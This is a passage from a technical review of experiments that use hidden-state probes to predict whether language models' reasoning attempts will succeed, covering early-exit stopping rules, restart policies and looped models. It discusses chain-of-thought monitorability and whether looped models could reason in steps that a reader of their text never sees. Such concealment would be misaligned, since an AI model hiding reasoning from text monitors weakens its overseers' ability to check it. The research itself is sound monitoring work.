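The question-only baseline used the problem's official difficulty level, its topic, five simple measures of its text and the identity of the model. Bulut then added fifteen summaries of the first 512 tokens, some measuring the model's uncertainty about the next token and others how far the hidden state moved from one token to the next. Adding these raised the AUROC from 0.83 to 0.85, a gain of 0.026 before rounding. The interval for the gain ran from −0.054 to +0.167, so it did not meet the criterion of an interval entirely above zero. On a second target, whether fresh attempts of about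 4,096 tokens usually solve the problem, the added features lowered the AUROC by 0.090, again with an interval that includes zero.

This test is weak evidence either way. It had only 33 attempts, and a gain of 0.167 would matter a great deal in practice. For Gemma, the baseline already ranked all 16 test attempts perfectly, so it could not be improved. For Ministral, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to 0.76 on 17 attempts. The fifteen summaries also discard most of what a hidden state contains, so a full probe might have found more. Bulut accurately describes the result as a failure to detect a gain and treats the within-question comparison as the stronger evidence.

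### What a half-finished attempt is worth

A prediction that an attempt will fail is a reason to restart only if a fresh attempt would do better. Researchers have often studied the value of partial reasoning by cutting a chain of thought at several points and sampling continuations from each. Each continuation has a limited number of tokens, and later cuts leave less work to do. If most continuations succeed from some point onwards, this may be only because the rest of the solution now fits within the limit, rather than because the model had a breakthrough there.

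Bulut saw this happen with Ministral. With continuations limited to 1,024 tokens, some attempts seemed to have clear breakthroughs in the middle. When Bulut raised the limit to 4,096, the model solved the same problems continuing from only the first 16 tokens.

To separate the two effects, Bulut compared each continuation with a fresh attempt that had the same total number of tokens:

advantage(t) = success rate when continuing from token t with B more tokens − success rate of a fresh attempt with t + B tokens

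B was 1,024 tokens, not counting 512 reserved for the answer, so continuations from t = 896 were compared with fresh attempts of 1,920 tokens. Bulut sampled four continuations at each cut and four fresh attempts at each of four lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, and estimated the success rates for lengths in between. The reasoning before a cut counted as having special value if at least three quarters of its continuations succeeded, their success rate was at least 50 percentage points higher than that of fresh attempts, and a fresh attempt of 4,096 tokens did not usually solve the problem.

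The two models and 89 problems make 178 combinations, which Bulut calls cells. Only one cell met the conditions, a Gemma attempt in which continuing from token 896 beat a fresh start by 75 points. Two more cells had a large enough advantage, but fresh attempts of 4,096 tokens solved those problems too.

The data don't establish that such cases are as rare as one in 178. Bulut classed 84 of the 178 cells as unsolved, and in 43 more the model was on course to succeed within the first 16 tokens. A stretch of reasoning in the middle could have made the difference only in the remaining 51. Bulut also took only four samples per point, and a state with a true success rate of 50% will produce at least three successes out of four about 31% of the time. After four more samples at each of 148 ambiguous points in the largest group of problems, the model had still succeeded in three to five of eight tries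 at 55 of them. If success from a given point is close to a coin toss, no probe reading the state at that point could reliably predict the outcome.

Partial reasoning can still be useful. In nine Ministral cells where Bulut could match the token totals exactly, continuing always beat restarting, by a median of 31 points. Adding four cells without an exact match brings the total to thirteen, and in eleven of these a fresh attempt of up to 8,192 tokens reached the 75% threshold. On these problems, the partial reasoning mostly saved tokens and rarely led to a solution that the model could not have found by restarting with a larger budget.

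### Abandon or continue

The nine wins for continuing come from a favourable sample, because Bulut picked cells where continuations from the last cut had already succeeded in at least six of eight tries. These wins show that throwing away a good attempt is wasteful. But a system would abandon attempts that look bad, and the experiment has no matched comparison for those.

Among problems that could not be solved almost immediately, the share Ministral solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%. Abandoning a long attempt wastes tokens but seldom prevents a model like Ministral from solving the problem. Neither continuing nor restarting is likely to help a model like Gemma, so it may make sense to send the question elsewhere.

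Whether restarting works better than continuing also seems to vary among frontier models. Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, tested four of them on 57 olympiad problems that require full proofs, in blocks of 200,000 tokens. Let s(k) be the chance that an attempt has succeeded after k blocks. Continuing for another block adds s(k + 1) − s(k) to the chance of success, while restarting the unfinished attempts adds (1 − s(k))·s(1). If each block has an independent 20% chance of success, s(1) is 0.20 and s(2) is 0.36, so both choices add 0.16 after the first block. If s(2) is 0.50 instead, continuing adds 0.30, while restarting still adds 0.16.

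For GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the choice made almost no difference. Given a short sketch of a valid strategy, GPT-5.5 completed the proof within one block in 162 of 171 attempts, so a longer run could add little once it had a strategy. Claude Opus 4.8 often needed more tokens to carry out a strategy it already had, which favours continuing.

Restarting unpromising runs seems to be a poor strategy for coding agents. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 147,002 recorded runs to simulate a policy that stops unpromising runs after 20,000 tokens and begins again. They compared it with leaving every run alone under the same overall token limit. In 216 of 224 configurations, leaving runs alone was at least as good on both success and cost, and better on one of them. Seven of the other eight were ties. A restarted agent has to explore the code again with fewer tokens left.

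Their predictors also did no better than chance at telling successful runs from failed ones on the same task. In some configurations, restarting the runs with low scores still beat restarting the same share of runs at random, by up to two percentage points. Srinivasan and colleagues traced almost all of that gain to the choice of tasks. The policy mostly stopped runs on hard issues, which would probably have failed anyway.

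These predictors used text and counts of the agent's actions, so hidden states might have done better. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested hidden-state probes, and these too gave a weak signal early in a run. They then simulated monitors of varying quality and found that aborting runs early became worthwhile only when the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. Real monitors at that stage scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

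A probe may also miss the attempts that are most worth restarting. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) sampled continuations from many points along wrong attempts by Qwen3-8B at hard mathematics problems. In some attempts, the model could have succeeded until one step, after which almost every continuation failed. Even at the end of these attempts, a probe trained to predict correctness wrongly gave 81% of them a score of at least 0.5, compared with 47% of the wrong attempts that had remained recoverable throughout.

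### How far the result reaches

Bulut's within-question test covers one 7-billion-parameter model and 22 mathematics problems. The full-precision model wrote the attempts, but the hidden states came from a 4-bit version, which stores its weights at lower precision. The 4-bit version's most probable next token matched the recorded one 90.6% of the time. The difference between the versions could have hidden a faint signal, though the same states reproduced the pooled result. The restart experiment used two smaller models, also in 4-bit form. Larger reasoning models may behave differently.

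The test also does not cover hidden states at intermediate answers, where Zhang and colleagues placed their probes. By then, an attempt contains far more to judge than it does after four tokens. Bulut predicts that the same controls would substantially reduce Zhang and colleagues' figures too, but did not run them. With the question held fixed, Kirin did find a signal in a looped model before the answer appeared.

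### Using difficulty to allocate compute

A forecast of difficulty is still useful for deciding which model should answer a question, as in Lugoloobi and colleagues' routing, or how many attempts to make. Zhou and colleagues built a system that sets the number of attempts using the model's certainty over the first 1,000 tokens. In their data, this certainty ranked questions by difficulty fairly well but was close to chance at ranking attempts at the same question. The system keeps sampling until 32 attempts have passed a certainty threshold or it has made 256 attempts, so harder questions receive more attempts.

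Compared with making 256 attempts at every question and taking a majority vote, this used 82.4% fewer tokens, while accuracy fell from 78.71% to 78.44%. Giving more weight to attempts with high certainty in their last 500 tokens then raised accuracy to 79.54%. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because 256 attempts is far more than an easy question needs, and almost any reduction would save many tokens.

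Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found a similar advantage for coding agents. With a fixed number of tokens for many tasks, choosing tasks by their estimated chance of success and token use solved more of them than aborting unpromising runs did. Their simulation took each task's average token use from past runs, but a system facing new tasks would have to estimate it.

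## A looped model read before it commits to an answer

Kirin ran a test much like Bulut's on a looped language model and did find a signal with the question held fixed. After 48 tokens of reasoning, a probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of same-question pairs. But for anyone who wants to rely on reading a model's reasoning, the more important result is that a classifier given only the text of those 48 tokens did about as well.

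### One stack of layers, used four times

An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once. A looped transformer passes it through the same layers several times before choosing the next token. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, introduced the looped family that Kirin studied, called Ouro. If M stands for the whole stack of layers and h(0) for the token vectors that enter it, Ouro computes

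h(t) = M(h(t−1)) for t = 1, 2, 3, 4

and derives the probabilities for the next token from h(4). The larger Ouro model has 2.6 billion parameters and 48 layers, so each token goes through 192 layer computations while the model stores the weights of only 48. According to Zhu and colleagues, their models of 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models of 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks.

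Looping gives a model more sequential steps between one written token and the next. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) argues that looped models can simulate a chain of thought internally, and a person reading the output would see none of those steps. Looping is no longer limited to small research models. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model announced in November 2026, runs a block of its layers twice (Maier, 2026, *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice*). *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) discusses rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also uses looping.

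Looping gives a probe more hidden states to read. Kirin used Ouro-RLTT, a version of the 2.6-billion-parameter model with extra reinforcement learning, and saved the hidden states at layers 24, 36 and 47 on all four loops. Each state has 2,048 numbers. Averaging the states over the tokens read so far gives 3 × 4 × 2,048 = 24,576 numbers per attempt, which Kirin compressed with PCA and fed to a logistic regression.

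### Why the final-answer line came too late

Most of the experiments use Horizon Logic, a set of synthetic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. For example, if it is not raining, and the rule is that it rains whenever the valve is not closed, then the statement "the valve is closed" is true. Kirin sampled four attempts at each puzzle, of up to 448 tokens each, and told the model to finish with a line beginning "FINAL ANSWER".

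In earlier versions of the study, the probe read everything before the answer line. Its AUROC on 680 puzzles was 0.763, compared with 0.652 for surface features such as length and token confidence (the log-probabilities of the tokens the model sampled). Kirin described this as a prediction made before the answer. A later audit of 1,557 attempts found that in 56% of them, the model had already stated the correct conclusion in its reasoning. In the valve puzzle, the model wrote that the statement "is True" and then repeated this on the answer line. A probe that reads such text may only be checking a finished answer, which is easier than predicting one.

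The same test on GSM8K had two more faults. One was that the point where Kirin cut each attempt could reveal the label. To keep the answer out of the text, Kirin cut at the answer line or at the first appearance of the correct number, whichever came first. This could reveal the label because whether the correct number appears depends largely on whether the attempt succeeds.

The other fault was the token limit. With 224 new tokens, 60.6% of attempts at 600 problems counted as correct. With 448, the model was right in 94.2% of the attempts from which the grading program could extract an answer. The original procedure had marked 747 of 2,400 attempts wrong although their answers were right, so many of the attempts the probe learned to classify as failures had only run out of tokens. David's 512-token limit raises the same doubt, though for the looped model the size of the effect is known.

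### Forty-eight tokens, with no answer yet

For the new test, Kirin wrote a detector for stated answers. It flags phrases such as "the answer is C" or "cannot be determined", a boxed answer, or the puzzle's own statement after "therefore". Kirin finalized the detector and all thresholds before generating attempts at 599 new puzzles. The cut-off was 48 tokens, the longest opening at which at least 75% of the training attempts had not yet stated an answer.

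The test set contained 412 attempts with no detected answer in their first 48 tokens, and 45 of them were wrong. The probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. The interval for the difference runs from 0.129 to 0.365. The answer detector missed one format, which appeared in 15 of the attempts, but excluding these slightly increased the difference.

Like David's, this result compares attempts at different questions. Proof depth (the number of rules the model has to apply) and prompt length together reached 0.686 without any hidden states. Kirin combined these two measures with token confidence, and the hidden states improved on that baseline by 0.073, with an interval that includes zero.

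Kirin's original surface features did not include proof depth or prompt length. To measure their effect, Kirin first had to fix the probe that combined hidden states with surface features. Earlier versions ran PCA on both together. Because there were 24,576 hidden-state values and only a handful of surface features, the surface features kept almost no weight, and the combined probe was in effect the hidden-state probe alone. Kirin now runs PCA only on the hidden states and adds the surface features afterwards.

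Kirin then generated attempts at 1,164 harder puzzles, this time with the difficulty check planned in advance. The baseline contained token confidence and six facts about the puzzle, including which option was correct. No real system would be given the correct option, but the hidden states partly contain it. On the first set of puzzles, Kirin had trained a probe to predict which option an attempt would choose. For the 155 attempts that went wrong, the probe chose the correct option 69.7% of the time and the option the model gave only 17.4% of the time. A success probe could use information about the correct option without learning anything about the attempt, for example if the model fails more often on puzzles whose answer is "unknown".

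| What the predictor uses after 48 tokens (second set) | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.530 |
| Token confidence and facts about the puzzle | 0.681 |
| Hidden states | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

The hidden states added 0.053 to the full baseline, with an interval from −0.006 to 0.109. Whether the interval excludes zero depends on how the puzzles happen to be divided for cross-validation. It did in 16 of the 31 random divisions Kirin tried. There may well be a small gain, but it is no longer the clear advantage seen in the first test.

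### Two attempts at the same puzzle

The within-question test gave a firmer result. Kirin had 73 test pairs, from 43 puzzles, in which one attempt was right and the other wrong. The probe scored the right attempt higher in 74% of them (interval 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for token confidence and the puzzle features. The probe's figure was 71% across all 237 pairs in the second set, with each pair scored by a probe that had not trained on that puzzle, and 68% in the first set.

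Bulut found no such difference at any point between 4 and 512 tokens. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) measured how far an ordinary model's hidden state moved from one reasoning step to the next. It also found little early difference between right and wrong solutions, whose paths separated only later.

The timing of answers may explain much of Kirin's result. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the wrong attempt gave its final answer sooner than the right one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly but only 52% of the rest, which is close to guessing. It seems to detect attempts that are about to answer early, and on these puzzles early answers are often wrong. On Bulut's two most predictable problems, failed attempts were also much shorter than successful ones. Kirin ran the timing check after seeing the main result. About 30% of attempts gave no final answer within 448 tokens and were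 left out of the comparison, so slow failures are mostly missing, which could make early answers look worse than they are.

Kirin's other tests are consistent with this explanation, but neither is conclusive. On 2,000 GSM8K problems, the probe ranked 53% of 253 same-question pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61% that includes the 50% expected by chance. In that test, the timing of the answer hardly distinguished right attempts from wrong ones. Across problems, the hidden states added 0.059 to the baseline, with an interval that includes zero.

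The other test used Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model Ouro-RLTT was made from, on the same 1,164 puzzles. It ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly (interval 46% to 67%). Only 47% of this model's attempts gave a final answer, and Kirin had to shorten the opening to 32 tokens. Most of the openings Kirin read by hand contained no reasoning, because the model was still adding invented options to the puzzle's list. These intervals do not rule out a modest signal, but the positive result comes from only one model on one kind of puzzle.

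### A text classifier does about as well

A prediction made from a model's hidden states isn't evidence that its writing conceals information if a good reader of the writing can make the same prediction. Kirin tried three text classifiers, giving each the prompt and the same 48 tokens. The simplest counted words and short strings of characters. The other two were language models, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which Kirin fine-tuned for the task.

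| Predictor | AUROC, first set | AUROC, second set | Same-puzzle pairs ranked correctly, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.683 | 74% |
| DeBERTa on the text | 0.770 | 0.701 | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on the text | 0.552 | 0.651 | 62% |
| Word and character counts | 0.641 | not reported | 75% |

The best text classifier matches the probe in every column, and for same-puzzle pairs, even counting words is enough to match it. This fits the timing explanation, since a rushed attempt probably opens with different words.

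The first set is the weaker evidence. Ouro often keeps writing after it has answered, and Kirin originally graded the last answer in each attempt. When Kirin graded the first answer instead, DeBERTa fell to 0.523, while the probe scored 0.777. That would be a large advantage for the hidden states, but it rests on only 29 wrong attempts. The second set used first-answer grading from the start and had 59 wrong attempts in its test portion. On that set, there was no measurable difference between DeBERTa and the probe.

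How much a model appears to conceal therefore depends on how good the text classifier is. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), a probe on the first reasoning step reached an AUROC of 0.787, and a word-frequency classifier on the text of that step scored 0.197 lower. The paper attributes this gap to information in the hidden states but not in the text. On Kirin's first set, a word-count classifier also scored well below the probe, but a DeBERTa classifier closed the gap under the original grading.

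Other experiments have tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than information available from the question alone. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, predicted whether one model would answer correctly from the hidden states of a different model that had read the same question. In mathematics, the other model's states worked about as well as the model's own, even on questions that only one of the two models got right, where predictions can't rely on difficulty the models share. On factual questions that only one model got right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5%, perhaps because they reflect whether it has found the fact in memory. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states improved predictions of correctness by at most about three percentage points over features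 of the prompt.

This is mildly good news for monitoring. If the early signs of failure are in the text, a monitor can use them without access to the model's internals, which outsiders rarely have. But Kirin's classifiers learned from hundreds of puzzles with graded attempts. A person reading the same 48 tokens might notice nothing, and Kirin did not test human readers. The result also covers only success and failure, and a model's text could still omit other things.

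### From one loop to the next

Ouro runs the same layers four times, so Kirin could test after which pass information about correctness becomes readable. This needed more data than the puzzles supplied, so Kirin switched to ranking finished answers. Each test group held several candidate answers to a question in mathematics, coding, logic, general reasoning or alignment, and the probe had to pick one of the best. Random guessing would succeed 28% of the time.

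At layer 8, the probe succeeded 40% of the time on the first loop, 56% on the second and 63% on the third. The first-loop score was only 5 points better than that of a probe trained on shuffled labels, while the third-loop score was as good as those of probes on the model's last layers. Three other Ouro models showed the same pattern across loops.

When Kirin applied probes trained on the fourth loop to the first, they worked about as well as probes trained on the first, with a small loss only at layer 8. Probes trained on the first loop lost 11 to 21 percentage points when applied to the fourth. The two loops therefore seem to store the information along the same direction, but the signal is too faint in the first loop for a probe to estimate that direction well.

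These results don't show that the model begins to assess its own reasoning on the second loop, because the candidate answers came from public datasets and many of the wrong ones were deliberately corrupted versions of correct answers. In a small test on 16 questions, the ranking probes did no better than chance at identifying which of the model's own attempts were right. A probe on MiniCPM-2B, an ordinary transformer, picked a best answer 54% of the time, compared with 63% for Ouro-RLTT on the same groups, so this kind of ranking doesn't require looping.

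More loops can make a probe worse. In *Loop as a Bridge*, Chen, Liu and Shao (2026) ran Ouro models with one to eight loops on solutions that a much larger model had written. As the number of loops rose, the models' stated verdicts on whether a solution was correct improved, while probes on their hidden states slowly became worse. The errors in these solutions were real ones, on problems that the larger model solved about half the time. Such errors are probably harder to spot than deliberate corruptions, which may be why the two studies' results differ.

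Many of the changes between loops don't affect the model's output. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) examined eight looped models, four from the Ouro family. In six of the eight, including all four Ouro models, the first loop already favoured the eventual token in 76% to 89% of cases, and later loops mostly strengthened that choice. The exceptions still matter, since at those rates 5 to 12 of the first 48 tokens would change after the first loop. On 50 of Kirin's puzzles, Ouro-RLTT solved 38% in at least one of two attempts when it ran one loop, and 84% when it ran two loops.

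### Declining to answer, and trying to do better

The clearest practical gain came from abstention, where the system accepts only the highest-scoring attempts. When Kirin accepted 70% of 614 puzzle attempts, the accepted answers were 92.6% accurate if chosen by probe score and 88.4% accurate if chosen by surface features. This gain of 4.2 percentage points reduced the number of wrong answers among the 430 accepted from about 50 to about 32.

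This probe read everything up to the final-answer line, which often included a stated conclusion. That doesn't matter for abstention, which can wait until the reasoning is complete. The probe that read only 48 tokens was less useful, and its one advantage is that it is available sooner. Kirin compared it with a baseline that used the length and confidence of each finished attempt and the agreement among the four attempts at each puzzle, and the probe added nothing measurable.

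To use that advantage, a system would have to drop weak attempts before they finish. Kirin simulated this with an older ranking probe on 180 hard puzzles. The probe kept two of six attempts after 80 tokens, then chose between them once they finished. The chosen answer was correct 45.6% of the time, a higher rate than 95% of random selections of two attempts achieved. Finishing three attempts and letting the probe choose among them gave a correct answer 40.6% of the time, but the interval for the difference includes zero, and dropping attempts early used slightly more tokens (868 per puzzle against 814).

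None of Kirin's attempts to make the model reason better worked. Kirin chose directions in seven ways and added them to the hidden states, but the success rate did not change consistently. The most elaborate method used a small network, trained by reinforcement learning, to supply the direction. This raised the reward during training, but on 12 new tasks the model succeeded 47.9% of the time, compared with 45.8% with a random direction and 43.8% with no steering. Giving extra loops to the puzzles that a probe marked as hard did no better than assigning them at random. Kirin also fine-tuned the model to associate one direction with correct answers. Adding that direction then raised success by 0.8 points, well within the margin of error, and the fine-tuning lowered the model's ordinary accuracy by 9.4 points.

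Steering has had mixed results in other models too, and these trials were weak tests of it. Several used only six to twelve tasks, and most of the changes to the hidden states were very small. The steering directions also came from older probes, so nobody has yet tried to steer Ouro with the signal that predicted success after 48 tokens.

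## Checking intermediate answers and stopping when one looks right

After 4 or 48 tokens, a model has barely begun reasoning, but later in a long chain of thought it has usually written down an answer at least once and gone on to check it. Zhang and colleagues trained probes to judge these intermediate answers, then used the scores to decide when to stop the model. In their main test, this removed about 24% of the tokens with almost no loss of accuracy. They concluded that reasoning models encode whether an answer is correct but fail to use that information. The experiment demonstrates the savings on that test but doesn't provide enough evidence for this conclusion.

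### From a chain of thought to labelled answers

Zhang and colleagues split each chain of thought into paragraphs and looked for seven cues: "wait", "double-check", "alternatively", "make sure", "another way", "verify" and "to confirm". A paragraph with a cue started a new chunk, which ran until the next cue. Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, then extracted each chunk's answer, if it had one, and compared it with the reference answer. The researchers merged chunks without an answer into the nearest chunk that had one, so every chunk had one answer, labeled right or wrong. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, 1,000 MATH problems gave 6,259 training chunks averaging 615 tokens, and 77% of the answers were right.

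The same cue can mark different kinds of events. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that an early "wait" more often begins a revision, while a late one tends to begin a re-check of an answer the model has already settled on.

The labels may also contain errors. Gemini was told to extract an answer if a chunk "reaches a result at the end", and it saw the reference answer but not the question. If a chunk ended with a correct partial result, such as a side length when the question asked for an area, Gemini could have marked it wrong. A probe could then score well partly by telling finished solutions from unfinished ones.

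The probe takes the last-layer hidden state at the chunk's last token and outputs a probability that the answer is right. Zhang and colleagues' search selected a linear probe in 15 of 24 cases.

### Results on mathematics and logic

The 24 cases pair each of six models with each of four datasets. Five of the models, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, are distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on its written reasoning. The sixth, QwQ-32B, was trained with reinforcement learning. Three datasets are mathematical (GSM8K, MATH and AIME), and the fourth, KnowLogic, contains synthetic multiple-choice logic questions.

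For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K, 0.84 on MATH, 0.80 on AIME and 0.67 on KnowLogic. Larger models generally did better. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B exceeded 0.9 on AIME, but that test had only 104 answers to 25 problems.

Zhang and colleagues describe all the AUROCs as above 0.7 and the calibration errors as below 0.1, but their tables are slightly less favourable. Besides the AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic, six of the 24 calibration errors are 0.10 or higher, with a maximum of 0.14. Four of the six are on AIME.

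Accuracy is especially misleading on AIME. The probe for R1-Distill-Llama-8B was 85% accurate there, but its precision and recall imply that only about 12% of the test answers were correct. Labeling every answer incorrect would therefore have been about 88% accurate.

To see whether the probes generalized, the researchers tested them on datasets not used to train them. The table gives the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the expected calibration error in brackets.

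| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

The probes for GSM8K and MATH work well on each other's problems, but neither ranks logic answers well. The logic probe transfers to mathematics better in ranking than in calibration. On AIME, it ranks answers as well as a probe trained on AIME, but its probabilities are off by 0.31 on average. The GSM8K and MATH probes are also badly calibrated on AIME, probably because they were trained on mostly correct answers. A threshold set on one dataset could therefore fail badly on another, even if the probe still ranks answers well.

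How well a probe transfers to another dataset also depends on the model. A probe trained on MATH reached an AUROC of 0.89 on GSM8K for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B but only 0.55 for QwQ-32B.

### Looking ahead within a chunk

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether a probe could judge an answer before the model had written it. They gave every paragraph in a chunk the label of the chunk's answer and trained a new probe on the hidden state at the end of each paragraph. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, accuracy peaked at 79% at the end of the chunk. It was lower by 14 points at 10% of the way through the chunk, by 10 points at 50% and by 5 points at 95%.

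That makes 65%, 69% and 74%. The original MATH probe's accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 70% of the test answers were right, so calling every answer right would match or beat the new probe until near the end. The new probe may still carry useful information earlier, because its training weighted right and wrong answers differently, which can lower accuracy without making its ranking of answers worse. The calibration error reached its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, but this is also weak evidence, because a constant score of 0.7 would be well calibrated here too.

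Also, the model has usually written an answer before the chunk begins. The MATH test had 3,380 chunks from 491 problems, so only about 15% were the first chunk in their trace. The others all follow at least one stated answer, which the model may be about to repeat. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) tracked candidate answers in eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. In over 90% of cases, each new candidate answer was the same as the one before it.

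A probe applied halfway through a later chunk can therefore do well by classifying the previous answer. Kirin found a similar problem in earlier work on the looped model, where the text before the answer line often already contained the conclusion. Zhang and colleagues would need to report results for first chunks separately to show that the hidden states predict an answer the model has not yet written.

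### Whether long reasoning training creates the signal

Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which comes from the same base model as R1-Distill-Llama-8B but writes short solutions. On MATH, this probe was much worse at ranking answers and less well calibrated than the reasoning model's probe. The gap remained when they tested that probe on final answers only. They suggest that training on long chains of thought may strengthen a model's ability to verify itself.

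Besides the training of the models, the two set-ups differ in the number of examples for each probe and in the text that precedes the hidden states. A short solution isn't split into chunks, so the ordinary model's probe had one example per problem, while the reasoning model's probe had about six. The ordinary model's last token follows a single attempt, but by the end of a long chain of thought, the reasoning model may have reached the same answer several times by different methods, which is evidence that the answer is right.

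He et al. compared the same two models under one protocol, reading their hidden states early in the solution. On MATH, the AUROC across problems was 0.65 for both models. Within problems, it was 0.49 for the ordinary model and 0.51 for the reasoning model. On GSM8K, the within-problem AUROC was slightly higher for the reasoning model, at 0.62 compared with 0.56. Long reasoning training therefore seems to make little difference early in the solution, though it could still matter at the end of a chunk.

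There is also evidence that the long text helps even without the training. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that the confidence ordinary models state in words became better calibrated when examples in the prompt led them to reason slowly, explore alternatives and check their work. A fairer version of Zhang and colleagues' comparison would give both models' probes the same number of examples and have both models read the same long solutions.

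### The stopping rule

The rule for early exit uses the original probe at the end of each chunk:

1. Choose a threshold, such as 0.85.
2. When a chunk ends, compute the probability that its answer is right.
3. If the probability exceeds the threshold, stop and return that answer.
4. Otherwise, continue to the next chunk. If no score exceeds the threshold, return the model's own final answer.

Suppose a model is asked how many positive divisors 360 has. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The model might produce the following trace and finish after 2,000 tokens. The scores are invented for this example.

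| Chunk | Tokens so far | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the exponents, 3 × 2 × 1 | 500 | 6 | 0.30 |
| "Wait", adds 1 to each exponent first | 900 | 24 | 0.82 |
| "Verify", lists the divisors | 1,300 | 24 | 0.88 |
| "Alternatively", counts them in pairs | 1,700 | 24 | 0.93 |

With a threshold of 0.85, the rule stops after the third chunk and saves 700 tokens, or 35%. With 0.9, it stops after the fourth and saves 15%. If the first chunk had scored 0.87, the rule would have returned 6 at the lower threshold, before the model wrote the correction. A fixed cut-off after one chunk would return 6 whatever the score.

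Zhang and colleagues tried the rule with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH test set of about 500 problems. Without early exit, accuracy was 88.6%. A threshold of 0.9 kept the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens. Lowering it to 0.85 used about 24% fewer tokens and gave 88.2%, a loss of about two problems. At 0.8, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with roughly 82.5% for a fixed cut-off that used a similar number of tokens.

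These figures come from varying the threshold on the test problems, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse. The experiment was also a simulation, in which the researchers took finished traces and worked out where the rule would have stopped the model. A live system would have to recognise where a chunk ends and find the answer in it without the later text that helped define the chunks. *LYNX* (2025), a later method, avoids part of this problem by deciding at the cue words.

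Stopping at the first score above the threshold also becomes riskier with each wrong answer the model considers. Suppose each wrong answer independently has a 5% chance of exceeding the threshold. If a model goes through ten wrong answers before finding the right one, the chance of stopping too soon is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Scores within a trace are probably correlated, which would lower this figure. The risk is greatest on hard problems. On a mix of mostly hard mathematics benchmarks, *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation* (2026) found that stopping on the confidence of a single step gave 44% accuracy, compared with 55% for full reasoning. That confidence measure differs from Zhang and colleagues' probe, but the stopping rule has the same weakness.

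The savings and accuracy loss from similar stopping rules, with and without a probe, vary with the model and the threshold. *NEAT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested DEER, which ends the reasoning at a high-confidence intermediate answer but judges confidence from the model's output instead of its hidden states. On MATH problems, DEER cut Qwen3-8B's average length from 5,140 tokens to 1,935, but accuracy fell from 94.6% to 88.7%. With R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, it saved less, and accuracy fell only from 92.2% to 89.6%. *The First Impression Problem* (2025) reports that, on a character-counting task, stopping with a probe at a threshold of 0.85 cut the reasoning by about two thirds and lowered accuracy from 73.4% to 69.3%. Raising the threshold to 0.95 kept accuracy at 73.1% and still saved about a quarter of the tokens.

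### Unused knowledge or reasonable checking

The stopping experiment shows that an outside probe, trained on thousands of labelled answers, can find places where more reasoning adds little. Chen Zhao, who worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, went further in a university article, saying that models have a sense of when they are right "but they don't use it on their own". The experiment doesn't show that the model doesn't use this information. The signal may influence when the model stops, but less strongly than a threshold of 0.85 would.

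Hidden states affect whether a model keeps checking. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) found features just before the word "wait" that raise or lower its probability. Changing some of these features led the model to start again, double-check or express uncertainty. To test whether information about correctness also affects checking, researchers could change the hidden state along the probe's direction and see whether the model stops sooner, which Zhang and colleagues did not try.

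Continuing to check can also be a sensible response to uncertainty. If a probe is calibrated, an answer it scores at 0.85 has a 15% chance of being wrong. If more checking would fix a third of those errors without spoiling any correct answers, it would raise the chance of success by five percentage points. Whether that is worth several hundred tokens depends on how serious an error would be.

Kang and colleagues measured how much R1-Distill-Llama-8B gained by reasoning past its first candidate answer on a 500-problem version of MATH. Accuracy rose from 84.4% at the first answer to 89.0% at the end. The model used an average of 1,920 tokens before the first answer and 1,024 after it, so about a third of the tokens produced the 4.6-point gain. Much of the checking was redundant, as Zhang and colleagues' savings also suggest, but always stopping at the first answer would have been a poor policy.

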